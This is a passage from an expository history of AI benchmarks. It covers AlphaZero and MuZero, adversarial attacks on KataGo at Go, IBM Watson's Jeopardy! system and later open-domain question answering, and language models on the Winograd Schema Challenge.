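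MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and was slightly better at Go. It also set a new record on a standard collection of 57 Atari video games, beating the previous best system on 42 of them. DeepMind slightly overstates the result when it says MuZero mastered the board games without knowing the rules. MuZero still received the legal moves in the actual position, though not in the positions it simulated, and the game's actual rules still determined who had won. The chess version also received the last 100 board positions, which it needed to predict draws correctly.

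### The method was general, but the players were not

*Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero with being the first to show that a program can be both general and strong. This is true of the training procedure but not of the trained networks. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, starting each time from random numbers, so training on 44 million chess games did not help AlphaZero learn shogi. The chess network could not have taken a shogi position as input, because it was built for an 8-by-8 board and shogi has a 9-by-9 one. Its output covered 4,672 possible moves, while the shogi network's covered 11,259.

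One could reasonably count the training procedure and DeepMind's computers as the real system, and the trained networks as its products. That system was arguably general, because it could probably have produced a superhuman player within days of being given the rules of a new board game, while Deep Blue's team had spent years on one game. But the expert-system builders of the 1980s could have said the same about their method, and no one thought their medical programs were general. AlphaZero's method was much easier to adapt to another game, although engineers still had to write a description of the board and moves for each one.

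AlphaZero was limited to two-player games in which both players see everything. MuZero could also handle single-player games, but Schrittwieser and colleagues noted that it did not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker.

In judging whether Go needed general intelligence, the trained system matters more than the method used to build it. AlphaGo learned from human games, but they were all games of Go, so it did not benefit from pretraining on broad data. The first system to reach the top human level could only play Go, which makes Go, like chess, a clear case of a narrow system beating a task once thought to need general intelligence.

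### The attacks on KataGo

These programs are on average far stronger than people, but they can also lose in ways that no good human player would. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. The adversary could only make ordinary legal moves, but during training it could query KataGo's network to see how it would play in any position. KataGo itself stayed fixed. The adversary first faced early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

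The first adversary received 0.13 percent as much training as KataGo and won 99.9 percent of its games against a version that did not look ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then banned KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

The researchers trained a new adversary against the protected version, using about 14 percent of KataGo's training budget. It learned to lead KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. The adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against ordinary KataGo searching 4,096 positions a move. The researchers estimated that KataGo was already much stronger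 than the best humans at that setting. More search helped, but KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games when it searched ten million positions a move, which can take over an hour even on a powerful home computer.

Human amateurs easily beat the adversary, although it beat a program that could beat any professional in a normal game. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on KGS, and won even after giving it nine free stones, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose. People also used the attack successfully against several other strong Go programs, so the weakness was not unique to KataGo.

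KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions in which this attack was under way. By May 2023 the original adversary was winning almost none of its games. But after more training, the adversary used a slightly different version of the attack and won 47 percent of 400 games against the new KataGo searching 4,096 positions a move. When KataGo searched 100,000 positions a move, the adversary won 17.5 percent of 40 games.

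Further training did not solve the problem either. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested a KataGo network from December 2023 that had received more than twice as much of this defensive training. When KataGo searched 512 positions a move, a new adversary won 91 percent of its games by repeatedly getting it to give away two stones. This attack did not use rings, though it weakened more than the ring attacks did when KataGo searched deeply.

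Self-play probably leaves gaps like these because a program practises mostly against its own style of play, so it rarely encounters the strange positions an opponent could force on it. The attacks weaken the claim that machines have mastered Go. By Hofstadter's standard of beating *anyone*, KataGo had not mastered Go in 2022, because Pelrine could beat it reliably. But the attacks do not show that narrow systems are more fragile than general ones. Image classifiers have similar weaknesses, and Wang and colleagues acknowledged that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable.

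A professional who lost a large group this way would probably watch for the attack in the next game. KataGo's network does not change while it plays, so the attack kept working until its developers noticed the problem and added the positions to its training. As with Deep Blue in 1997, the program relied on people for that part of the learning.

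## What beat Jeopardy!, and what later beat open question answering?

IBM's Watson, a narrow system, beat two of the greatest champions of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, after about four years of work aimed at that one contest. General models later took over the wider task of answering factual questions on any subject, which researchers call open-domain question answering. This shift was more gradual, and for part of that time the best systems were specialized ones that engineers built on top of pretrained models.

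### Why a quiz looked like a test of general intelligence

In chess and Go, a program can list every legal move, but a quiz has no list of possible answers. In *Jeopardy!*, three contestants see a clue, and the first to press a buzzer may answer, winning money if right and losing it if wrong. They have about three seconds to decide. The clue can be about anything, and the wording is often a joke. In a category called "Lincoln Blogs", contestants had to identify Secretary Chase's resignation from a clue in which the president complained that Chase had submitted it for the third time and said he was now accepting it.

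Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010), in *Building Watson*, measured the breadth of the subject matter in a random sample of 20,000 clues. The clues used 2,500 different words for the type of answer wanted, such as "maneuver" for a clue about castling in chess. The 200 most common words covered less than half of the clues, so building a database for each of those types, much like expert systems, would have left most of the problem unsolved. In 2010 Watson could look up the answer directly in a database for fewer than 2 percent of clues.

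David Ferrucci, who led the project, said that work on natural language went to "the heart of what we think of when we think of human intelligence", according to IEEE Spectrum's *IBM's Watson Goes to Med School*. This is close to Shapiro's reason for calling language AI-complete. IEEE Spectrum's *IBM's Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday* reported that AI experts called Watson's victory even more extraordinary than Deep Blue's. But Ferrucci's team wrote in 2010 that winning the quiz would not settle question answering in the way that Deep Blue may have settled chess. IBM and the show's producers agreed to leave out clues with pictures or sound and clues that the host has to explain, so the contest was slightly narrower than the ordinary show.

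### How Watson answered a clue

Watson's design, which IBM called DeepQA, combined more than 100 techniques for analysing language, finding possible answers and weighing evidence. The team did not expect any of them to be reliable alone. One of the team's example clues, "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", is simple enough to follow through the whole process.

Watson first analysed the grammar of the clue and looked for its *focus*, the words that the answer would replace to turn the clue into a statement. Here the focus is "He", so the answer should be a man, and the clue also supplies an event and a date. Watson could split more complicated clues into parts. For example, one clue described the northernmost of the four countries with which the United States had no diplomatic relations. It was easier to find the four countries first (Bhutan, Cuba, Iran and North Korea) and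 then work out which lay farthest north.

Next, Watson searched for candidate answers. It had no internet access during play, but the team had already loaded it with encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles, literary works and related material from the web. Watson ran several search programs on each clue and took document titles and names from the results, which gave it several hundred candidates. For about 85 percent of clues, the right answer was in the top 250. For the rest, the later stages could not recover it. Watson then cut the list to about 100 with a quick, rough scoring.

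For each remaining candidate, Watson searched again with the candidate's name added to the words of the clue. For Nixon, this produced the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." One scoring program counted the words the sentence shared with the clue, giving rare words more weight. Another measured the longest stretches of matching text, such as the date. Neither could separate Nixon from Ford, because both names appear in the same sentence. A third program compared who did what to whom. The clue describes the person who was pardoned, and in the sentence that is Nixon, so Nixon scored higher than Ford.

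Other programs checked dates and geography. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the leading candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau, and Watson could rule out Thoreau because he was born in 1817. For a clue about the country that shares Chile's longest land border, simple search scores favoured Bolivia because newspapers had often reported its border dispute with Chile. Geographical evidence and passages that matched the clue better put Argentina ahead.

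Watson also got some of its knowledge from statistics on large amounts of text. *Building Watson*, a set of slides by Ferrucci (2010), gives the example of a clue about the liquid that cushions a cell's nucleus. Watson had found a passage that described cytoplasm as a fluid, but it still needed evidence that a fluid can count as a liquid. It got this from patterns in text, not from WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of how words relate. Language models later got nearly all their knowledge in roughly this way, though by a very different procedure.

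Watson then merged candidates that were different names for the same thing, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and weighted and combined the scores to estimate how likely each answer was to be right. The engineers ran Watson on thousands of old clues with known answers and trained a model to find the weights that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Special kinds of clue, such as puzzles, had their own weights.

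Watson pressed the buzzer only if its confidence in the top answer passed a threshold. Gianchandani (2011) reported in *Watson's Lead Developer*, from a talk by Ferrucci, that Watson raised this threshold when it was ahead and lowered it to take more risks when it was behind. At first, answering one question took two hours on a single processor. IBM cut this to two to six seconds by spreading the work over 2,880 cores.

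### From 13 percent to the match

When the project began, IBM already had a question-answering system that four people had worked on for six years. It ranked among the top three to five systems in TREC, a US government-backed evaluation. The team spent four weeks adapting it to *Jeopardy!* and tested it on 500 clues. The table compares its results with those of Watson and of human winners. *Tools and Methods for Building Watson* (Brown, Epstein and colleagues, 2013) provides the figures for the final Watson, and the rest are from Ferrucci and colleagues.

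| System or player | Clues attempted | Attempts that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's earlier system | 100% | 13% |
| The same system, most confident answers only | 5% | 47% |
| Watson, end of 2008 | 70% | about 70% |
| Watson, 2010 | 70% | about 85% |
| Watson, final version | 100% | 71.1% |
| Typical human winner | 40–50% | 85–95% |
| Ken Jennings, 2004 | 62% | 92% |

The human figures cover only clues on which the player beat two opponents to the buzzer, so Jennings may have known many more answers than he gave. Watson's figures, which don't depend on the buzzer, put it in the range of past winners by 2010, but they don't show that it knew more than Jennings.

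No single breakthrough explains the improvement. The team ran more than 7,000 experiments in about four years and wrote over 500,000 lines of code. When Brown and colleagues removed all 50 evidence-scoring programs, accuracy fell from 71.1 to 50.0 percent, but removing any one program lowered it by less than one percentage point. By 2010 progress was slowing, because the remaining problems were either very hard or affected few clues.

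The match ended on 14 January 2011 at IBM's research laboratory, as Ferrucci (2013) recalled, and the show aired a month later. Watson's opponents were Jennings, who had once won 74 games in a row, and Brad Rutter, who had won more than $3 million on the show. The final totals were $77,147 for Watson, $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter (PBS 2011). Scientific American's *Paging Dr. Watson* had polled 26 staff members beforehand. Half expected Watson to win, but none expected such a wide margin.

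Part of the margin came from speed on the buzzer. Watson buzzed first on 24 of 30 clues on the second day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Jeopardy!' challenge, Day 2* (2011). Its two champion opponents presumably knew many of those answers too. Ferrucci's team had written before the match that one or two games are too few to measure question answering, and that large bets on a few clues can decide the result. The tests on thousands of unseen clues are therefore better evidence than the televised score, and they support the more modest conclusion that Watson performed at about the level of a champion.

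Watson's best-known mistake was answering Toronto to a clue in the category "U.S. Cities". The clue asked for the city whose two largest airports are named after a hero and a battle of the Second World War, and the answer was Chicago. According to Gianchandani, Watson gave Toronto a confidence of only 14 percent and Chicago 11 percent, and would not have buzzed on an ordinary clue, but every player must answer the final one. Watson had learned from past games that categories are an unreliable guide, so it did not limit its answers to U.S. cities. The team had earlier tried a strict rule for a category about months, restricting answers to the twelve calendar months after Watson repeatedly failed to name a month, but Watson then missed a clue whose answer was Ramadan.

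### How far Watson carried over

Watson could answer questions on a huge range of subjects, but it was still a narrow system. It answered one kind of question, usually with a name or short phrase that some document stated outright. DeepQA was more general than Watson. In 2008 the team tried it on the TREC questions, which are more plainly worded than *Jeopardy!* clues, and it got about 35 percent right. After the team spent a few weeks adding components from older TREC systems and retraining the weights, it got more than 60 percent, which beat those older systems at their own task. DeepQA was therefore a general method for one family of tasks, as AlphaZero's training was for board games, although adapting DeepQA took far more work by hand.

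Adapting Watson to medicine was a bigger step. Ferrucci and Brown (2012) wrote in *AdaptWatson* that for a new subject, engineers had to collect suitable texts and a large set of training questions, specialists had to check Watson's answers and evidence, and researchers had to invent algorithms for problems that had no ready solution. Inventing algorithms was the most expensive part, and they expected this work to shrink as the stock of algorithms grew.

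Watson's first medical trials stayed close to the quiz format. IBM added medical textbooks and guidelines, trained Watson on 5,000 questions from Doctor's Dilemma, a competition for trainee doctors, and tested it on 188 new ones. The main measure was whether the right answer appeared among Watson's top ten, an easier standard than in *Jeopardy!*. A contributor to The Health Care Blog typed the three sample questions from IBM's article into Google and found the correct answer at the top of the results each time.

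Medical problems differ from trivia questions. Lally, Bagchi and colleagues (2017) explained in *WatsonPaths* that a typical medical problem describes a patient with several symptoms and test results, and that no single document contains the answer. They built a system that broke the description into separate facts, put a series of smaller questions to Watson and combined the answers in a network of probabilities. It beat Watson alone on multiple-choice questions from medical exams. But the part that extracted facts from a description found only 65 percent of the relevant items, and 29 percent of what it extracted was wrong.

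Hospital records were even harder to work with. A presentation on the medical project, hosted by NIST (the US standards agency), reported that Watson's developers were surprised at how primitive the records were in 2011. Doctors could not search a patient's file for a word such as "rash". Much of the text was copied from earlier notes, abbreviations varied, and lists of a patient's problems were sometimes contradictory. IBM had chosen a quiz for which millions of words of clean reference text were available, but hospitals had nothing similar.

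In 2011 IBM hoped to have a medical version of Watson ready in perhaps 18 months. About four years after the match, IEEE Spectrum reported that the expected revolution had not arrived and that each medical use still took laborious training and much handcrafting. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson-based adviser for cancer doctors and shelved it in 2016 without bringing it into routine care. The University of Texas auditors who disclosed the cost criticized how the hospital had managed the contracts but took no position on the technology. In 2018 the medical news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations from another product, Watson for Oncology, and attributed them to training on a small number of invented patients. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics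 business to the investment firm Francisco Partners.

These failures are weaker evidence about DeepQA than they look, because IBM used the name Watson for many products, some of which had little in common with the quiz machine, and bad contracts and messy records would have hurt any system. But they do show that winning at *Jeopardy!* did not produce a machine that could learn medicine by reading, although some of the publicity had suggested it would.

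### From reading to remembering

Researchers outside IBM turned to simpler systems that learned more from examples. *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017) introduced DrQA, a system with two parts. A *retriever* picked five articles out of more than five million by matching words and pairs of words with the question. A *reader*, a neural network trained on questions paired with passages, then marked where in the text the answer began and ended. The reader answered about 70 percent of one set of questions correctly when it was given the right paragraph, but DrQA answered fewer than 30 percent when it had to search all of Wikipedia.

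This design first used pretrained models as components. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oguz and colleagues (2020) replaced word matching with two copies of BERT, a language model that Google had pretrained on books and Wikipedia. They fine-tuned the copies to turn a question and a passage that answers it into similar lists of numbers. This lets the retriever match a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* with a passage that mentions only a "villain".

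In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (2020), Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer fine-tuned T5 to answer questions from memory, without consulting documents. Google had pretrained T5 to fill in missing stretches of web text. The same year, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered questions without being fine-tuned for the task. Its prompt contained 64 sample questions with their answers, followed by the new question.

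*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) compared GPT-3 with T5 and RAG on two shared tests. TriviaQA consists of questions by quiz enthusiasts, and Natural Questions of real queries that people typed into Google. RAG was a fine-tuned system that looked up passages in Wikipedia and passed them to a pretrained model to write the answer.

| System | How it answered | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
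|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | Fine-tuned, from memory | 60.5% | 36.6% |
| RAG | Fine-tuned, with Wikipedia | 68.0% | 44.5% |
| GPT-3 | 64 examples in the prompt, from memory | 71.2% | 29.9% |

So in 2020 the general model beat the specialist systems on one test and lost badly on the other, Natural Questions. GPT-3's developers suggested that this test depends on fine details from Wikipedia that their model had not retained. The specialist systems also had an advantage that had little to do with skill, because about 30 percent of the test questions in such datasets were near-copies of training questions, whose answers fine-tuned systems had already seen (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020).

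Looking things up still helped as models grew. Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022) built Atlas, which combined an 11-billion-parameter model with a retriever that finds relevant text. After training on only 64 examples from Natural Questions, Atlas answered over 42 percent of the test's questions correctly, about three points more than a model roughly 50 times its size that answered from memory. By 2025, companies routinely connected general models to web search, so the same assistant could answer from memory or look for a source.

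OpenAI made a harder test, SimpleQA, in 2024 by collecting 4,326 short factual questions that its earlier model GPT-4 had got wrong at least once. GPT-4o, its main model at the time, answered about 38 percent correctly from memory. GPT-4.5 reached 62.5 percent in February 2025, and a version of GPT-4o with web search reached 90 percent the following month. Google reported 72.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, without search, in November 2025 on a cleaned-up version of the test. Because OpenAI chose questions that were hard for models, these scores understate how often the models are right on ordinary questions.

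In September 2025, OpenAI published a comparison of two of its small models on SimpleQA without search. o4-mini answered 24 percent of the questions correctly and 75 percent incorrectly, and declined to answer 1 percent. The newer model, a small version of GPT-5, answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent incorrectly, and declined 52 percent. The researchers argued that most tests encourage guessing because they give no credit for "I don't know". *Jeopardy!* deducts money for wrong answers, so these errors would have cost a contestant a lot. That penalty is why Watson's engineers had spent so much effort on its confidence estimates.

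A specialist system was the first machine to play *Jeopardy!* at champion level, as in chess and Go. The history of open question answering favors general models, though less firmly. DrQA scored low, and scores rose once researchers built on BERT and T5, which fits the claim that broad pretraining had been missing. But few groups kept developing systems like Watson after 2011, so nobody knows how much another decade of work would have improved them. GPT-3 scored 71.2 percent on TriviaQA and Watson scored 71.1 percent on *Jeopardy!* clues, which are usually more convoluted, but scores from different tests can't rank the systems. It is easier to compare how they were built, because GPT-3's developers had not designed it to answer trivia, and the same model could also translate and write code.

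## How did machines come to pass tests of commonsense?

General models, or systems built directly on them, were the first machines to do well on the Winograd Schema Challenge, the best-known test of common sense. Before 2018, programs with hand-coded knowledge and neural networks designed for the test did little better than guessing. Researchers then tried language models pretrained on large amounts of text, and by 2020 the best scores were around 90 percent, a few points below people's. The evidence that general models beat the task is stronger here than for question answering. But several of the test's creators have since concluded that a machine can pass it without having common sense.

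### Two sentences, one word apart

"The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Most readers know at once that "it" means the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so readers seem to rely on knowledge about objects and containers. A pair like this is a *Winograd schema*. In the test, a program gets one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, and has to pick which of two things the pronoun refers to.

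The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the test and named it after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contains a similar pair about a town council that refuses demonstrators a permit. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012), in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, offered it as an alternative to the Turing Test, in which a program can hide its ignorance behind jokes and evasive replies. (Davis is the same Ernest Davis who reviewed Hofstadter's forecast about chess.)

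They expected the changed word to defeat most tricks. A program that always picks the noun nearest the pronoun, for example, will be right about one sentence of each pair and wrong about the other, so it will score 50 percent. The same goes for any clue that does not depend on the changed word. They also ruled out pairs that a program could answer from word associations. In a sentence about women who stopped taking pills because they were "pregnant" or "carcinogenic", only the women can be pregnant, so a program could ignore the rest of the sentence. They also rejected a sentence about a race car passing a school bus, because "race car" and "fast" so often go together, and suggested replacing the race car with a delivery truck. Finally, they called the test "Google-proof", arguing that words like "give" and "receive" appear in such similar contexts that even a huge collection of text would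 not help much.

The Winograd schema test allowed any method, but Levesque and colleagues thought the most likely to succeed was writing down commonsense knowledge in a formal language and giving the program procedures for reasoning with it. They considered the stronger claim that anything that answered the questions correctly would very probably be thinking in the full human sense, but preferred to say that it would be doing something we would count as thinking in a person. Both claims resemble Shapiro's view that solving an AI-complete task makes a system intelligent. Yet in the same paper they rejected CAPTCHAs as a test of thinking, because a program might learn to read distorted digits from an enormous database and the task was too limited to support a general conclusion. Critics soon made the same objections to Winograd schemas.

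### What happened to hand-coded knowledge

The only contest took place in 2016 at IJCAI, a leading AI conference, with a $25,000 prize for scoring at least 90 percent in two rounds. Because good schemas are hard to write, and Davis could write only about three an hour, the first round used 60 ordinary pronoun problems, mostly from published books and articles, without matching twin sentences. *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*, by Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, reports that four teams entered six programs and that the best score on the day was 48 percent. Unexpected punctuation in the input files had caused errors in three of the programs, all by Quan Liu of the University of Science and Technology of China. On corrected files, two of them reached 58 percent.

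Random guessing would have scored 44 percent, an organizer told IEEE Spectrum in *Winograd Schema Challenge Results*. The best program got 35 problems right, compared with about 26 expected from guessing. People scored above 90 percent. No team qualified for the second round, which would have used real Winograd schemas, or for the smaller prizes that NYU's *Updated Winograd Schema Challenge Contest Rules* offered for scores above 65 percent.

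Most of Liu's rivals used hand-coded knowledge. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), a review co-written by two of the three people who introduced the contest's schemas, reported that these programs contained only the knowledge needed for the published examples and did no better than chance on new ones. Expert systems had failed in much the same way, for a similar reason.

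In 2019, Arpit Sharma's reasoning program solved 84.2 percent of a set of 285 sentences when people translated each sentence into logical form and supplied the relevant background facts. When software did the translating, the program solved fewer than half. Its logic worked, but it could not reliably get from an English sentence to the right facts, so people had to do the part that required understanding.

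In 2018, a program by Ali Emami and colleagues became the first to beat chance on the standard set of 273 sentences. It used hand-written rules to search the web for evidence and scored 57.1 percent. Neural networks designed for the problem without a pretrained language model scored between 52.8 and 62.4 percent on the full set.

Hand-written rules remained useful on small, well-defined groups of schemas. Hong and Bennett (2020), in *Tackling Domain-Specific Winograd Schemas with Knowledge-Based Reasoning and Machine Learning*, combined rules with BERT, Google's pretrained language model. In one experiment the combination solved 36 of 40 schemas, while a version of BERT trained on similar examples solved 19. In a second experiment the scores were closer, at 32 and 30. The schemas came from a single domain, and someone would have to write new rules for each additional domain.

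### Asking which sentence is more likely

Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, two researchers at Google, dropped the hand-coded knowledge altogether. Because a language model predicts each word from the ones before it, it can also estimate how likely a whole sentence is. They replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and let the model compare the results. For the trophy, the comparison is between

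P("is too big" | "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy")

and the same probability with "the suitcase" as the last two words. The higher probability decides the answer. Scoring only the words after the substitution generally worked better than scoring the whole sentence, because a model may simply find one noun more likely than the other before it has seen the word that matters.

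A single model reached 56.4 percent on the 273 sentences, and ten models together reached 61.5 percent. Trinh and Le then collected nearly a million web documents whose wording overlapped most with the test questions, not the answers, and trained four more models on them. All fourteen models together scored 63.7 percent. On the 60 contest problems, a smaller group scored 70 percent, well above Liu's 58 percent.

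OpenAI's GPT-2, a larger language model trained on web text, scored 70.7 percent on the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2019, also without being trained specifically on Winograd schemas. In *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues (2019) instead fine-tuned BERT, which scored 61.9 percent before fine-tuning. Training it on about 1,300 easier pronoun problems that students had written for an earlier project raised its score to 71.4 percent. Adding 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences, each with a repeated noun blanked out, raised it to 72.5 percent.

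The next jump came from RoBERTa, a version of BERT pretrained for longer and on more text. In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned it on the students' problems and got 83.1 percent. They then fine-tuned it on WinoGrande, their own much larger collection of problems in the style of Winograd schemas, and got 90.1 percent. In 2020 GPT-3 scored 88.3 percent without fine-tuning, getting five fewer sentences right than the better RoBERTa model.

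| System | Training for this kind of problem | Score on the 273 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Web search with hand-written rules (2018) | None | 57.1% |
| Trinh and Le's 14 language models (2018) | None, but some text chosen to resemble the questions | 63.7% |
| GPT-2 (2019) | None | 70.7% |
| BERT (2019) | None | 61.9% |
| BERT (2019) | About 1,300 pronoun problems | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa (2019) | About 1,900 pronoun problems | 83.1% |
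| RoBERTa (2019) | WinoGrande, over 40,000 problems | 90.1% |
| GPT-3 (2020) | None | 88.3% |
| People | None | 92.1–96.5% |

### Pretraining or practice?

Several groups trained on the students' pronoun problems, so the two contributions can be roughly separated. A 2018 system that used the problems without a pretrained language model scored 56 or 63 percent, depending on which later account is right. With much the same practice, BERT reached 71.4 percent and RoBERTa 83.1 percent, so better pretraining added something like twenty points or more. The comparison isn't exact, because the groups put the questions to their models in different ways, which affects the scores. Ruan, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Unsupervised Pretraining and Sentence Structure Modelling for Winograd Schema Challenge*, got only 52.0 percent from BERT without fine-tuning, ten points less than Kocijan's team.

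Training on the task also helped. It added about ten points to BERT's score, and using WinoGrande's problems instead of the students' added another seven to RoBERTa's. Some of this gain probably came from learning the form of the test. Training on the Wikipedia sentences alone, which didn't come in pairs, added nothing to BERT's score. When Kocijan's team trained BERT on half of the students' problems, it scored 70.3 percent if they kept both sentences of some pairs and 66.3 percent if they kept one sentence from every pair. The difference is only 11 test sentences, but it suggests that BERT benefited from seeing that one changed word can reverse the answer.

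Within a year, GPT-3, a larger model trained on more text, got nearly the same score without this practice, so the practice was not essential. The fine-tuned RoBERTa also owed much of its score to broad pretraining, whether or not one calls it a narrow system. Specialized systems stalled, and scores jumped once researchers used pretrained models, as we would expect if general models were responsible for the progress. However, only a few groups worked on Winograd schemas before 2018, so the failure of specialized systems is weaker evidence than decades of failed effort would be.

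### Biased and leaked questions

The schemas were less Google-proof than hoped. In 2018 Paul Trichelair and colleagues found that a program could answer 37 of the 273 sentences from simple associations. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. "It" is easy to identify as the roof because people repair roofs far more often than trees. Trinh and Le's models got 83.8 percent of these easy sentences right but only 60.6 percent of the others.

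The same group also swapped the two candidates in every sentence that still made sense afterward, which swapped the right answer too. After fine-tuning on the students' problems, BERT changed its answer correctly in only 55 percent of these cases. The rule-based web searcher did so in 90 percent, although it got far fewer sentences right overall.

But associations cannot explain the later scores. A program that got all 37 easy sentences right and guessed on the rest would average about 57 percent. If RoBERTa got every easy sentence right, it still answered almost 89 percent of the harder ones correctly.

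Leaked answers are harder to rule out. The schemas have been on the web since about 2011, and Levesque and colleagues had said their test would work only if nobody posted the answers there. OpenAI's developers searched GPT-3's training text for test questions, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* marks the Winograd results with an asterisk because they found some evidence of contamination. Across all their tests, they concluded that either their method had greatly overestimated the contamination or the contamination had made little difference to the results.

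Sakaguchi and colleagues built WinoGrande to remove such shortcuts. They paid crowd workers to write pairs of sentences about people or physical objects, and other workers discarded any that were ambiguous or answerable by association. The researchers then used RoBERTa to turn each problem into a list of numbers, trained 64 simple classifiers on random portions of the data, and threw out problems that at least three-quarters of the classifiers got right. They repeated this until few such problems were left. One pattern they caught this way was that a flattering word usually went with the candidate described more favorably, so the person who climbed the advanced wall was the "strong" one.

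People answered 94 percent of the remaining problems correctly. Trinh and Le's method fell to 50.9 percent. RoBERTa reached 79.1 percent after training on more than 40,000 WinoGrande problems, but did about as well as guessing when trained on only 160. Sakaguchi and colleagues warned that their own 90.1 percent on the original schemas might partly reflect biases in those schemas. They also estimated that, if models did not improve, matching people on WinoGrande would take more than 118,000 training problems. In 2021 a fine-tuned version of Google's larger T5 model reached 91.3 percent with no more WinoGrande problems than RoBERTa had used, although it had also trained on other commonsense tests.

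Kocijan, Davis and colleagues doubted that WinoGrande was a better test. They found sentences that gave away the answer, such as one about square tablecloths that could not cover round tables because the tablecloths "were square". Others were hard for anyone to follow.

Elazar and colleagues (2021) made the broadest criticism of the results. They argued that loose scoring, leftover biases and knowledge leaking from the training text had created much of the apparent progress, and the models they tested did significantly worse after they corrected for these problems. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues quoted this argument with approval, but pointed out that it applied to systems trained on labelled examples, not to the newer ones that succeeded without them. The important example is GPT-3, whose score can't come from fine-tuning on biased practice questions, although it could still come partly from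 leaked ones.

### A defeat without common sense?

In their review, "The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge", Kocijan, Davis and colleagues accepted that machines had largely beaten the test but denied that this showed common sense. They had assumed that a machine would need commonsense knowledge and reasoning to work out what a pronoun refers to. They now called that assumption a mistake, because a computer may do a task differently from people.

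In February 2011 Hofstadter wrote to Davis, warning that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for one kind of sentence without any progress on understanding. He had assumed that only a thinking machine could win at chess, but he didn't assume the same about this challenge. Ed Hovy told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it. Kocijan, then a graduate student at Oxford, and his colleagues later got BERT to 72.5 percent.

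The review gives several reasons for the denial. The schemas cover only a small part of common sense: just one involves reasoning about what someone knows of another person's beliefs, and they hardly touch farming or crafts such as knitting. Models that chose the right answer often could not pick out the correct explanation for it. A model fine-tuned to resolve pronouns might "know" that big things don't fit in small ones for that purpose only, and be unable to use the fact to follow a story or plan how to load a van. The language models of the time also made many nonsensical mistakes elsewhere.

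Trinh and Le had taken the opposite view of their own, much weaker system. For each sentence, they looked for the two words that most pushed the model towards its answer. In 97 of 133 cases, these included the special word that reverses the meaning, which they took as a sign of a good grasp of commonsense knowledge. Saba (2018), in *Is there a 'Simple' Machine Learning Method for Commonsense Reasoning?*, replied that their paper had serious flaws and that no data-driven method could be a serious model of the reasoning that language requires. Noticing which word matters is some evidence of sensitivity to meaning, but a system that gets more than a third of the answers wrong does not have a good grasp of commonsense knowledge. Saba's claim about data-driven methods has held up worse, since such methods later approached human scores.

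The review makes a strong case that passing the test doesn't prove common sense. Its evidence that language models lack common sense is more dated, because it comes mainly from GPT-3 and earlier systems. The review even says that language models would probably solve new schemas on subjects the collection had missed, which would be odd if they had only learned a trick for the existing sentences. And unlike Deep Blue, the programs that beat the schemas had learned from text about nearly everything.

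### Newer models

WinoGrande became a routine test for new language models. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists scores of 69.2 percent for the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA 2, 80.2 percent for the largest, 83.7 percent for Google's Gemma 2, and 87.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4 with a few examples in its prompt. GPT-4 did slightly worse than the fine-tuned T5 of 2021, although it could do far more. WinoGrande's creators never released the answers to its final test questions, so researchers usually report scores on a second set whose answers are public, and models could have seen those answers in training.

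*WinoWhat* reworded problems from WinoGrande. Every model tested did worse on the new versions, although there was little sign that models had memorized the originals. Rewording should make little difference to a person who understands the sentences, so some of the models' skill still depended on how a problem was phrased. Much stronger models have since replaced them. WinoGrande is no longer very informative about the newest models, because a model that scores in the nineties already matches the people who took the test, and some of the remaining errors are caused by flawed questions.

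Kocijan, Davis and colleagues had suggested replacing such tests with longer tasks that have no single correct answer, such as discussing a long document or carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions. General models now do both routinely. Their mistakes still matter, but people who deny that these models have common sense can no longer point to a type of everyday language task that the models cannot attempt. The argument is now about how often they fail, and a test of a few hundred pronouns cannot help settle it.

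## Did translation fall to specialized systems or to general models?

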